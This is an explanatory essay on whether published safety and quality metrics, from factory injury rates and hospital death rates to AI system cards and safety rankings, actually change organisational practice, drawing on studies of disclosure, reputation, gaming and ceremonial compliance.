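# Whether published safety and quality metrics change behaviour or are only for show

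## What it takes for a published number to change practice

Organisations whose work can hurt people often publish figures about how safe or how good that work is. Factories report injuries, hospitals report deaths after surgery, restaurants post hygiene grades, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) release test results along with their models. A *published metric* is any such number, grade or test result that an organisation, or someone rating it, makes public. American policy has relied on such disclosure since at least the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, according to *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013). Disclosure appeals to governments because they can require it without setting standards, levying taxes or paying subsidies, and count on other people to react to the information.

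CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026) argues that mandated disclosure succeeds in one industry, though it also quotes critics who call it "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law".

People care about *outcomes*, such as deaths, failures and harm. Outcomes are often rare, slow to appear or hard to count, so organisations usually publish a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome. A metric is *for show*, even if it is accurate, when publishing it changes how the organisation looks but not what it does.

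### The chain from publication to outcome

For publication to do its work in the ordinary way, five things have to happen in order:

1. An organisation, or someone rating it, publishes a number.
2. Someone with influence over the organisation sees it, such as a customer, a regulator, a journalist or a future employee.
3. A consequence follows, or the people in charge fear that one will.
4. They change what the organisation does.
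5. The outcome improves.

Weil and colleagues describe an "action cycle". Consumers have to notice the information, understand it and use it in their choices, and companies then have to notice the changed choices and respond by reducing the risk. Every step can fail. Consumers may not care, or may have no alternative. Campaign groups that act on the public's behalf may have aims of their own. Companies may misread why their customers left.

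*Realist review* (Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar chain for hospital star ratings and surgeons' report cards, with a different way for each stage to fail. The measurement may identify the wrong hospitals, for instance if it isn't adjusted for how ill their patients were. The published version may oversimplify or exaggerate. The public may respond with apathy or panic instead of the reproach the scheme's designers expected. The hospital may then try to discredit the rating instead of improving.

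A published number will often fail to change practice even when each of the four steps after publication is fairly reliable. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 41% of the time.

Disclosure can sometimes change practice without the second link, though. Weil and colleagues cite research finding that some chemical companies required to disclose their toxic pollution cut it before the public or the press had reacted. Water agencies required to disclose contaminants in drinking water did the same. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures*, which draws on interviews with people who run mutual funds, goes further. It argues that the duty to write accurate disclosures and keep them current shapes how funds design and manage their products, even if no ordinary investor reads them. The interviewees are insiders describing their own diligence,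 so their claims should be discounted somewhat. They also describe legal oversight, so someone with influence does read the disclosures, but inside the firm.

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, examined eight major transparency policies and concluded that such policies work only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the people who disclose it. The mutual fund interviews, however, suggest that embedding it in the disclosers' decisions may sometimes be enough.

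### How the chain breaks: an invented factory

A hypothetical factory has 400 workers, 24 of whom are injured in a typical year, a rate of six per 100. It also has a large ammonia tank that has never leaked. The owner starts to publish the injury rate.

In May 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, issued a rule requiring employers in dangerous industries to submit their injury records for posting online. In *OSHA’s final rule to ‘nudge’ employers to prevent workplace injuries, illnesses*, the U.S. Department of Labor reasoned that job seekers would look for safer plants, that employers competing for good workers would put more into prevention, and that no employer would want to be publicly known for running a dangerous workplace. When it announced a later rule, the department again said it believed public access to the data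 would reduce injuries. These statements show what the regulator expected to happen and are not evidence that it did.

Suppose nobody who matters looks at the factory's figure. The town has no other large employer, and the local paper never finds the page. The rate stays at six, and the owner has published an *ignored number*. People can ignore a number even when someone puts it in front of them. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) includes a randomised trial by Gourevitch and colleagues of a website that compares hospitals. In the intervention group, 6.8% of women chose a hospital with a low caesarean rate, compared with 7.0% in the control group.

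Suppose a big customer does see the rate and complains. The owner appoints a safety committee, prints a policy, hangs posters, and runs the presses as before. This response is *ceremony*, and if the owner is answering a rule, lawyers and sociologists call it *symbolic compliance*, which means meeting the rule in form without changing the conduct its makers wanted to change. More generally, a gap between what an organisation formally declares and what it does is called *decoupling*.

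The owner could instead offer every shift a bonus for a month without injuries. Workers then stop reporting sprains, the nurse records cuts as first aid, and the rate drops to 4.5 while 24 people a year still get hurt. This is *gaming*, which means improving a metric without improving the outcome it is meant to measure. OSHA recognised this danger, and its 2016 rule also targeted employers' programmes that promote safety in name but discourage workers from reporting injuries.

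In the last failure, the owner acts in good faith. He fits guards to the presses and buys better gloves, and injuries do fall from 24 to 18. But nobody inspects the ammonia tank, the one thing on the site that could kill dozens of people, because a tank that has never leaked adds nothing to the injury rate. This is *sincere work on the wrong thing*. Sociologists call it *means-ends decoupling*, where an organisation carries out the practice it declared but the practice does not produce the intended outcome. The guards were worth fitting, but anyone who judged the safety of the whole site by the injury rate would be badly wrong. Weil and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospitals, which may act in ways that increase unreported risks if they must disclose only some aspects of patient safety.

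The factory that games the metric and the sincere one both publish a rate of 4.5. A third factory that had both fitted the guards and repaired the tank would publish the same rate, so an outsider who has only the published figures cannot tell the three apart.

### Accuracy, influence and outcome

Arguments about published metrics tend to run three questions together. Is the number accurate? Does it influence decisions? Does the outcome improve?

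Whether a number is accurate, whether it influences decisions, and whether the outcome improves are largely separate questions. An accurate injury count has no influence if nobody reads it. An undercount can still be useful if it shows that most injuries happen at one press, because the manager then knows which press to fix. In the ammonia tank case, the number was accurate and influential, but the worst danger remained. The outcome can also improve when the number is neither accurate nor influential, for example if the owner replaces the old presses with automatic ones to save on wages.

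Of the 45 studies of published hospital performance data that Prang and colleagues reviewed, only seven could check, in one setting, whether a change in behaviour went along with a change in results. Another 24 looked only at how patients, doctors and hospitals responded, and 14 looked only at the quality of care. Overall, the reviewers found "moderate" evidence that publication stimulates improvement work and improves clinical outcomes. "Moderate" here means that more than half of the relevant studies found a significant benefit, regardless of its size.

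### What AI developers and their raters publish

Published AI metrics come in four main kinds.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The scores are easy to compare, but they distinguish models poorly once most score near the maximum. Some safety benchmark scores also rise simply because models become more capable in general. Presenting these gains as gains in safety is called *safetywashing*.

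A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It often contains benchmark scores and the results of more specialised tests for dangerous abilities.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the "if-then commitments" at the core of these policies. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, then the developer will tighten security and monitor use. A framework is in effect an attempt to write down the fourth link of the chain before anyone knows the number. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The report calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders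 have done little to check whether developers comply.

The fourth kind is a *ranking by outsiders*, which grades the company more than the model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine AI companies in six areas, working from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and three companies failed. The index also describes the companies' safety frameworks as having "weak teeth".

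Weil and colleagues advised governments to look for other tools when experts don't agree on a metric for the risk. AI may well be such a case, since Bengio and colleagues call research into metrics for AI's capabilities and effects "immature and fragmented". Yet these metrics may have become influential before becoming accurate, because Bengio and colleagues also report that companies and governments rely partly on them for very consequential decisions about releasing models.

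### Why an improving number proves little by itself

If the factory's rate falls from 6.0 to 4.5 in the three years after the owner begins to publish it, the rate might have fallen even without publication. Factories throughout the trade may have been getting safer machines, or the owner may have begun to publish after an unusually bad year and the rate then returned to normal.

The effect of publishing is the difference between the factory's actual rate and the rate it would have had without publishing. Nobody can observe the second rate, so researchers usually estimate it from a *comparison group* of similar factories that published nothing over the same years. If the comparison group's rate fell from 6.0 to 4.8, publication can account for roughly 0.3 of the factory's fall of 1.5, or a fifth.

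Heart surgery supplies a well-known real case. In the early 1990s New York and northern New England ran statewide or regional programmes that reported deaths after coronary bypass operations, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. Deaths fell, and reports from both places credited the programmes. In 1997 Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, looked at Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting. Deaths in hospital there fell from 4.7% of patients in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the fall was 42%, comparable to the falls in the regions with programmes. (The adjusted fall is larger than the raw one because the 1994 patients looked sicker on paper. Either they were sicker, or hospitals had begun to record their illnesses more fully.)

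This doesn't show that publication was useless. Surgeons in Massachusetts could have learned from New York's results, in which case publication affected the comparison group too. A later study points the other way. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compared regions that had such programmes with the rest of the United States between 1994 and 1999. The adjusted odds of death were about a third lower in New York and a fifth lower in Pennsylvania. Those gaps are weak evidence on their own, since they could be older than the programmes. New Jersey provides stronger evidence. It was the only region to start its programme during the period and the only one where adjusted mortality fell significantly, as one would expect if the programmes worked. But it is only one state, and the study doesn't separate publication from organised improvement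 work, so it cannot show how much publication contributed.

Even a good comparison group gives only an average effect. Pawson and colleagues argue that reviewers of schemes like these should ask which mechanism operated, for whom, and in what circumstances, rather than "does it work?", because the same rating can succeed with one hospital and fail with another. This means checking each step between publishing a number and a change in practice, as well as whether practice changed.

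Researchers disagree about which step usually fails. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, are more pessimistic than Prang and colleagues. They write that little of the measurement in health services has been evaluated, and that the evaluations typically found little or no effect. They blame the design of the schemes, which relied on patients choosing better hospitals or on hospitals acting unprompted on their own weak results.

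There are three competing views on whether publishing a metric changes practice. The first is that it does when the people responsible fear being seen to do badly, which is called the reputation pathway. The second is that published metrics are mostly ceremony, because organisations can win approval for what they declare whether or not it matches what they do. The third is that people do change their behaviour, but only to improve the number, so the measure loses its value once people aim for it. This is known as Goodhart's law.

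## The view that publication changes practice through reputation

People who hold this view argue that publication changes practice when it threatens to disgrace particular organisations and the people who run them, even if no customers leave. They agree with the sceptics that patients rarely choose a hospital by its death rate and that most published figures have little effect.

### Three routes from a number to better practice

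Bevan and Hamblin compare three ways that measuring performance might improve it in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. The *change* route relies on professionals learning that their results are poor and improving them because they care about their work. This would work equally well if the results were sent to them confidentially. The *selection* route relies on customers using published results to choose between providers, so that poor performers lose business. The *reputation* route relies on managers and staff wanting to avoid being seen to fail, whether or not customers leave.

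Scotland relied on hospitals to improve by using comparisons of their results. From 1984 its health service issued reports of these comparisons, which later included survival after heart attacks and hip fractures. The compilers stressed that they were not producing a league table. Two evaluations found that the reports had little influence and that hospital staff rarely used them.

Bevan and Hamblin also report little support for the selection route, because systematic reviews found that patients did not use published performance figures to choose between hospitals. Many of the studies came from the United States, and if patients don't shop around in a market-based health system, they are unlikely to do so elsewhere.

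Bevan and Hamblin's argument that publication works through reputation relies on New York's reports of deaths after bypass surgery. They quote Mark Chassin's account of how four hospitals there set about improving. Insurers did not steer patients towards the better hospitals, and patients did not avoid the worse ones. Almost all the hospitals that used the data had been named by the state for unusually high death rates. Mediocre hospitals had the same detailed data but mostly did not use it.

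England used public shame more deliberately. From 2001 to 2005, official raters gave each hospital organisation between zero and three stars, largely for meeting targets on measures such as waiting times. The health secretary called the twelve hospitals that got no stars in the first year the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-star hospital, nurses demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Waiting times fell sharply in England, but at first rose in Wales and Scotland, which set targets without ranking hospitals. Bevan and Hamblin report a similar difference between the countries in ambulance response times.

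None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reputation. The Scottish reports used poor data, were hard to interpret and got little publicity, so they might have failed whatever the mechanism. English chief executives risked losing their jobs as well as their reputations, and Bevan and Hamblin say that separating the two effects needs more research. Funding may also have mattered. A five-country comparison that they quote links England's progress to "major funding boosts" as well as to targets and rigorous management, although they also cite work finding that funding doesn't explain the differences between the UK countries. So far, the evidence that pressure works better than no pressure is stronger than the evidence about which kind of pressure works.

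### What a report needs in order to hurt

If fear of disgrace is what moves managers, most published reports are badly designed for the purpose. Judith Hibbard, a health policy researcher at the University of Oregon, has worked out what a better one would need. Bevan and Hamblin state Hibbard's hypothesis as four conditions:

1. The report ranks organisations.
2. Its publishers distribute it widely.
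3. The public can easily understand it and see who is doing well and who badly.
4. Later reports follow, and show whether performance has improved.

Each condition makes a report harder for managers to ignore. A manager can disregard a report that nobody reads, or one so complicated that nobody can tell who did badly, and can wait out the embarrassment of a report that will never be repeated. In laboratory studies, Hibbard and colleagues had also found that people were more likely to use comparative data when the layout made high and low performers easy to identify.

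The four conditions don't all have to be met, since New York's reports met only three. The state did not rank hospitals, but it did identify those with unusually bad results.

### The Wisconsin experiment

In 2001 the Alliance, a purchasing cooperative of large employers around Madison, Wisconsin, published *QualityCounts*, a report comparing 24 hospitals by their deaths and complications. It listed the best performers at the top and the worst at the bottom. The Alliance put copies in the local newspaper and in libraries, and employers mailed it to their workers' homes.

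Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around the release. They randomly assigned Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or nothing. They dropped seven hospitals for lack of data, leaving 115 in the study. The private group makes the design useful, since private reports should work as well as public ones if professionals improve simply because they know their results.

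Nine months later the researchers asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. Their follow-up paper, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), covers the hospitals' actual results in the two years after the metrics were published.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
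| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics still "worse than expected" two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | nearly two-thirds of 12 |

The haemorrhage row shows the most striking difference. Managers believed haemorrhage was a major reason for their low scores. Those with private reports knew as much about their own obstetric results as those with public ones, but far fewer of them acted.

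Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before the report and the year after it, and found no shift away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones, so patients' choices did not cause the difference. Managers had not expected patients to move. Those at low-scoring hospitals in the public report thought it would harm their public image, but a hospital's score made no difference to what its managers expected for market share.

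The hospitals were also right about the report's effect on their image. Before publication, 40% of people surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Among those who had come across the report, 63% could do so soon after publication and 46% still could two years later. Almost half of this group had talked to someone about the report within two years, but only 10% had used it to choose or recommend a hospital.

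Managers in the public group were more doubtful of the data's validity than managers in the other two groups, and those at the lowest-scoring hospitals were the most dismissive. The hospitals in the public group still worked to improve their maternity care.

The experiment has several weaknesses, and they matter because so much of the reputation view rests on it:

- The researchers could not randomise the 24 public hospitals, which were simply the ones in the Alliance's area. Employers there may already have made them more responsive to questions of quality.
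- Hospitals reported their own improvement work.
- The two-year result for low scorers depends on eight hospitals in the public group. When Hibbard and colleagues ran a second analysis that adjusted for hospital size, the private-report hospitals improved about as much as the public ones. The discrepancy came mostly from one large regional hospital that got worse after the public report. The public group's lead returns if that hospital is left out, but leaving out an awkward case after seeing the results is not very reassuring.
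- In the same analysis, private reports did better than no report, so the change route seems to have some force after all.

The absence of any market shift is also weaker evidence against the selection route than it looks. More than 85% of doctors in the area belonged to groups that practised at only one hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospital would usually have had to change doctor. The randomised trial of the caesarean-rate website is better evidence against the selection route.

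The Alliance never published a second report. Managers had expected one within about two years, so Hibbard's fourth condition was met only in their expectations. That was apparently enough for a while, but presumably would not have been once managers realised that no second report was coming.

### Shaming one workplace to change its neighbours

Hospitals may be unusual, since their staff take professional pride in their work and the public cares a great deal about them. The strongest evidence from outside hospitals comes from workplace safety. In 2009 OSHA's national office told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 (or $45,000 in some regions). The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

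Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment, because publicity was close to random for factories near it. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but much more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers had no reason to try to keep their penalties just below it, and Johnson found no sign that penalties bunched on either side.

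Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, whose managers were most likely to have read about the penalty. In the 2017 working paper, *Regulation by Shaming*, neighbours of a workplace just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of one just below it. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release is therefore 0.45 divided by 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% fall from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.4. Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48%, so a press release about a neighbour seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection would.

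Serious accidents also fell. Over the next three years, neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers. These accidents are rare, and the result only just reaches statistical significance. Still, it measures an outcome, and an employer would find these accidents much harder to hide than a sprain.

Johnson's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The working paper's figure was "at least 40". The difference appears to come mostly from the size of the area counted. The lower figure covers neighbours within five kilometres, while the comparison in Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* includes similar workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, which improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each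 of them. The number therefore depends on how many similar employers are nearby. It also doesn't mean that press releases can replace inspections, because OSHA needs inspections to find the violations it publicises.

### Whose opinion employers feared

A press release also reminds managers that OSHA exists and issues fines, so neighbours might have improved for that reason rather than to protect their reputations. Johnson offers evidence against this explanation. If neighbours had been learning what inspectors were looking for, they would have cut the violations described in the press release more than other violations, but they did not. In a small sample, publicised workplaces also improved more than unpublicised ones with nearly identical fines, even though both had just been inspected and had little left to learn about enforcement.

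The third piece of evidence is that a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces in areas with above-average union presence, but had no detectable effect where unions were weaker. Johnson found the same split between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. Johnson interprets this to mean that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and that employers improve safety to avoid those demands. The evidence for this is indirect, because states with strong unions differ from others in many ways and Johnson did not observe workers making demands.

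Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cutoff and 554 press releases, and found that workers in the same county and industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips after a release. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership. There was no significant increase unless news outlets covered the release.

This supports Johnson's claim that workers matter, but it also makes the effect of reputation harder to separate from the effect of enforcement. The additional tips led to about 14% more tip-triggered inspections nearby, so a manager who read the local paper had good reason to worry about a visit from OSHA. Tips can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rise in tips faded after about six months, while Johnson found better compliance for three years.

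"Reputation" therefore covers at least two things. In Wisconsin, managers worried about their public image even though they didn't expect to lose business. Around OSHA's press releases, they seem to have worried about people with leverage over them. Those people are sometimes customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release about it. To the extent that the effect depends on such leverage, publicity should change less where nobody has it.

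OSHA's press releases also fail to meet two of Hibbard's conditions, since they don't rank employers or announce any follow-up on the same employer. But like the Wisconsin report, they come from an outsider, name an organisation with a bad result, and reach people whose opinion matters to its managers.

### Exposure and self-publication

These are all cases of *exposure*, in which someone else published a result that the organisation would rather have kept quiet. Many published metrics are *self-publication*, in which an organisation decides what to measure, what to release and how to present it. The evidence that publication changes practice through reputation comes almost entirely from exposure, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies to self-publication.

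A company that publishes its own results can choose whether to meet each of Hibbard's conditions. If it publishes only its own results, they don't show how it ranks against other companies. It can advertise a good figure and put a bad one deep in a long report. It can also pick a measure that few readers understand, and drop it the next year if the results get worse. An AI developer can do all of this with its system card, whereas an outside ranking such as the AI Safety Index is closer to the Wisconsin report.

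Good news also seems to motivate less than bad news. *A new economics of public services*, a comparison of the UK and New Zealand, argues that sanctions motivate people much more than rewards do, because they feel losses more keenly than equal gains. It quotes Adam Smith's remark that a sensitive man is "more humiliated by just censure than he is ever elevated by just applause". New York's mediocre hospitals, which had escaped censure, fit this pattern. If so, the reputation view implies that a company publishing flattering figures about its own safety will change very little, because its managers have nothing to fear.

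Praise may also change practice. In *Reputations count*, Bevan, Evans and Nuti (2019) argue from cases in Italy and the UK that "naming and shaming" improves poor performers, while "competitive benchmarking" among local peers can make good performers better. But benchmarking needs common measures and other organisations to compare with, which a company lacks if it is the only one publishing.

The distinction is harder to apply to the chemical companies and water agencies that responded to compulsory disclosure before the public did. They published their own figures, but the law determined what they had to report, and they could not stop when the numbers looked bad. This suggests that who controls the content of a report matters more than who publishes it. A voluntary figure could work similarly if a company committed in advance to a fixed measure and a publication date, and if enough people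 would notice when the figure did not appear.

Exposure depends on an outsider who is willing to keep doing it. *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that the first Trump administration discontinued OSHA's press-release policy in 2017. The releases stopped again in January 2025, according to *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025). By August 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* page again listed violators, including a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer facing $496,000 in proposed fines. An employer deciding whether to buy guards that will last twenty years may reasonably discount such an intermittent threat. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), a summary of Johnson's study, warns that press releases may also lose force as unions and local newspapers decline.

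## The view that published metrics are mostly ceremony

People who think published metrics are mostly ceremony argue that companies publish them because publishing itself earns approval. Customers, investors and regulators often reward an organisation for having a safety report or an audit, and seldom check the practices behind it. If an organisation can get that approval without changing how it works, the change is an unnecessary expense. This view also offers a reason for companies to publish flattering figures about themselves, which the reputation view struggles to explain because companies have little to fear from such figures.

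### Why organisations keep up forms they don't use

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) tries to explain why schools, hospitals and companies had more and more departments, policies and procedures that researchers repeatedly found had little to do with the daily work.

They argue first that outsiders support organisations that have the structures and practices society regards as marks of responsibility. An employer without a safety department looks negligent to insurers and courts, whether or not a department would have prevented any accidents. Unenforced No Smoking signs still protect a building's owner from charges of negligence. Economic forecasts reassure investors, though "no one may read, understand, or believe them", and if a plan fails, managers can point to the forecasts as evidence that they were prudent.

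The accepted forms then interfere with the work. They are general, so they may not fit a particular case. For example, a government-prescribed curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room. The forms also cost money, and different outsiders demand forms that contradict one another.

An organisation in this position loses support if it refuses the forms, and its work suffers if it follows them to the letter. If it admits that the forms don't fit, it loses the approval they were meant to earn, and if it promises reform, it concedes that the present arrangements are wrong. Decoupling avoids all of these problems because the organisation keeps the forms on display but lets its staff do the work as they see fit.

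This only lasts if nobody looks closely, because inspection would make the inconsistencies public. Managers therefore hand the work to professionals, whom others presume competent, and choose goals that are hard to fail ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). Outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because trust is more comfortable and more stable than checking.

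Published metrics can be ceremonial without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff often work hard behind the scenes to make up for formal structures that don't fit, and they took no position on whether the arrangement does harm overall. Later fieldwork supports the point about motives. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, some of the gaps were deliberate and others emerged without anyone planning them.

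Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car much more easily than an education. Safety from rare disasters also seems hard to judge, because even a neglected ammonia tank will usually go a year without a leak.

Meyer and Rowan's essay offers examples and hypotheses but no measurements of its own. They expected decoupled organisations to hide data about their results, and hospitals, for instance, to try to ignore their cure rates. But many hospitals' death rates are now published. The theory can cover such cases only if measurement and inspection can become ceremonies too. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this, but other writers worked it out in more detail.

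### When checking becomes part of the ceremony

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor can rarely tell directly whether teaching or nursing is good, so the auditor checks that the organisation has a system for controlling quality and records showing that the system is in use. Organisations respond by building such systems and keeping such records. The result reassures people, although the audit has not examined the teaching or nursing itself. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", and noted that when one fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

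Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that this pressure has made means-ends decoupling more common and more consequential. In means-ends decoupling, organisations carry out a policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that researchers have concentrated instead on policies that organisations never carry out.

The invented factory illustrates why transparency might cause such a shift. Suppose the customer who complained about injuries now wants proof that the safety committee exists. A printed policy is no longer enough, so the owner has to hold meetings, keep minutes and publish the attendance figures. This transparency closes the gap between policy and practice, which was easier to see. But the customer can't easily find out whether the meetings prevent injuries, and stops asking.

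Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear, their internal structures become more complex, reform never ends, and resources are often diverted from core goals. A policy carried out to no effect can therefore be worse than one that everybody ignores. A policy that requires a weekly committee meeting, for example, takes supervisors off the factory floor, while an ignored policy uses almost no resources. Bromley and Powell claim that means-ends decoupling, where policies are carried out but have no clear link to the goal, is now more common than the kind where policies are ignored. They base this on a review of earlier research, though, and nobody seems to have measured how common each kind is.

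In workplace safety, Drew Rae and David Provan draw a similar distinction in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). *Safety work* is anything people do in the name of safety, such as audits, briefings, risk assessments and training. The *safety of work* is whether people doing the job avoid harm. Some safety work physically changes the work, such as fitting a guard to a press. Much of it has other functions, such as expressing that the company cares, satisfying a client or producing procedures. Rae and Provan don't regard those functions as worthless, but they argue that organisations often have little evidence that a given activity makes the job safer.

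Feedback helps explain why such activities survive. Serious accidents are rare, so a manager learns slowly, if ever, whether a form prevents them, but hears from an auditor or a client within weeks whether someone filled it in. Published metrics can have the same problem because safety work is much easier to count than safety itself. A company can truthfully report more training hours and completed audits every year while the job gets no safer. Injury rates have other faults, but they are at least meant to measure harm.

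### A pledge without penalties

If the ceremony view is right, organisations that adopt a respected safety programme should often perform no better than those that don't. The chemical industry provided a good test. Its reputation collapsed after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours that members had to pledge to follow. In its early years the programme had no independent auditors and no serious penalty for ignoring the codes.

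Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with similar ones. They found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up its members' improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms with worse emissions for their industry were also more likely to belong, as one would expect if membership appealed to companies that needed a better image.

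This is good evidence against the pledge but weaker evidence against publication. Members and non-members alike had to disclose their emissions, so comparing them shows that the programme did not add to the effect of disclosure, but not how large that effect was. Joining was also voluntary, and firms that joined may have differed from the others in ways the emissions data don't capture.

The programme also covered safety. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. If both results hold, the programme was largely ceremony for emissions but did change how companies handled safety. That would make some sense, since an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

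### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a more direct test because it made publication compulsory. Employers increasingly use software to score or screen job applicants, and the software may favour some groups over others. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. Enforcement began in July 2023.

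The main published metric is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though not as proof. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

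In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 then advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

An employer with no audit on its website may still be following the law, so Wright and colleagues don't conclude that 95% of employers broke it. The employer might not use such software, or it might have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. It could therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, depending on how they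 describe their hiring. Of the 26 employers who answered an inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

Some employers probably hid their results. An employer who posts a ratio of 0.7 commits no offence under Local Law 144, but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination under federal law. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were that low. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began, although it may have stopped using the tool.

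A larger collection of audits, however, shows that employers and vendors were willing to publish some unflattering results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, though one low ratio is not very damning because a single audit can contain many.

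Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too little real data. In at least one audit, the auditor scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real people. Another auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it didn't have the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anything.

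Missing information of this kind affected 83% of the audits, and it can change the results substantially. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the most-selected group also has a rate of 50%, so the published ratio is 1.0. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, and the ratio would drop to 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever audits disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the worst case for each group separately, and those cases can't all be true at once. If the applicants with missing data resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share would be 28%.

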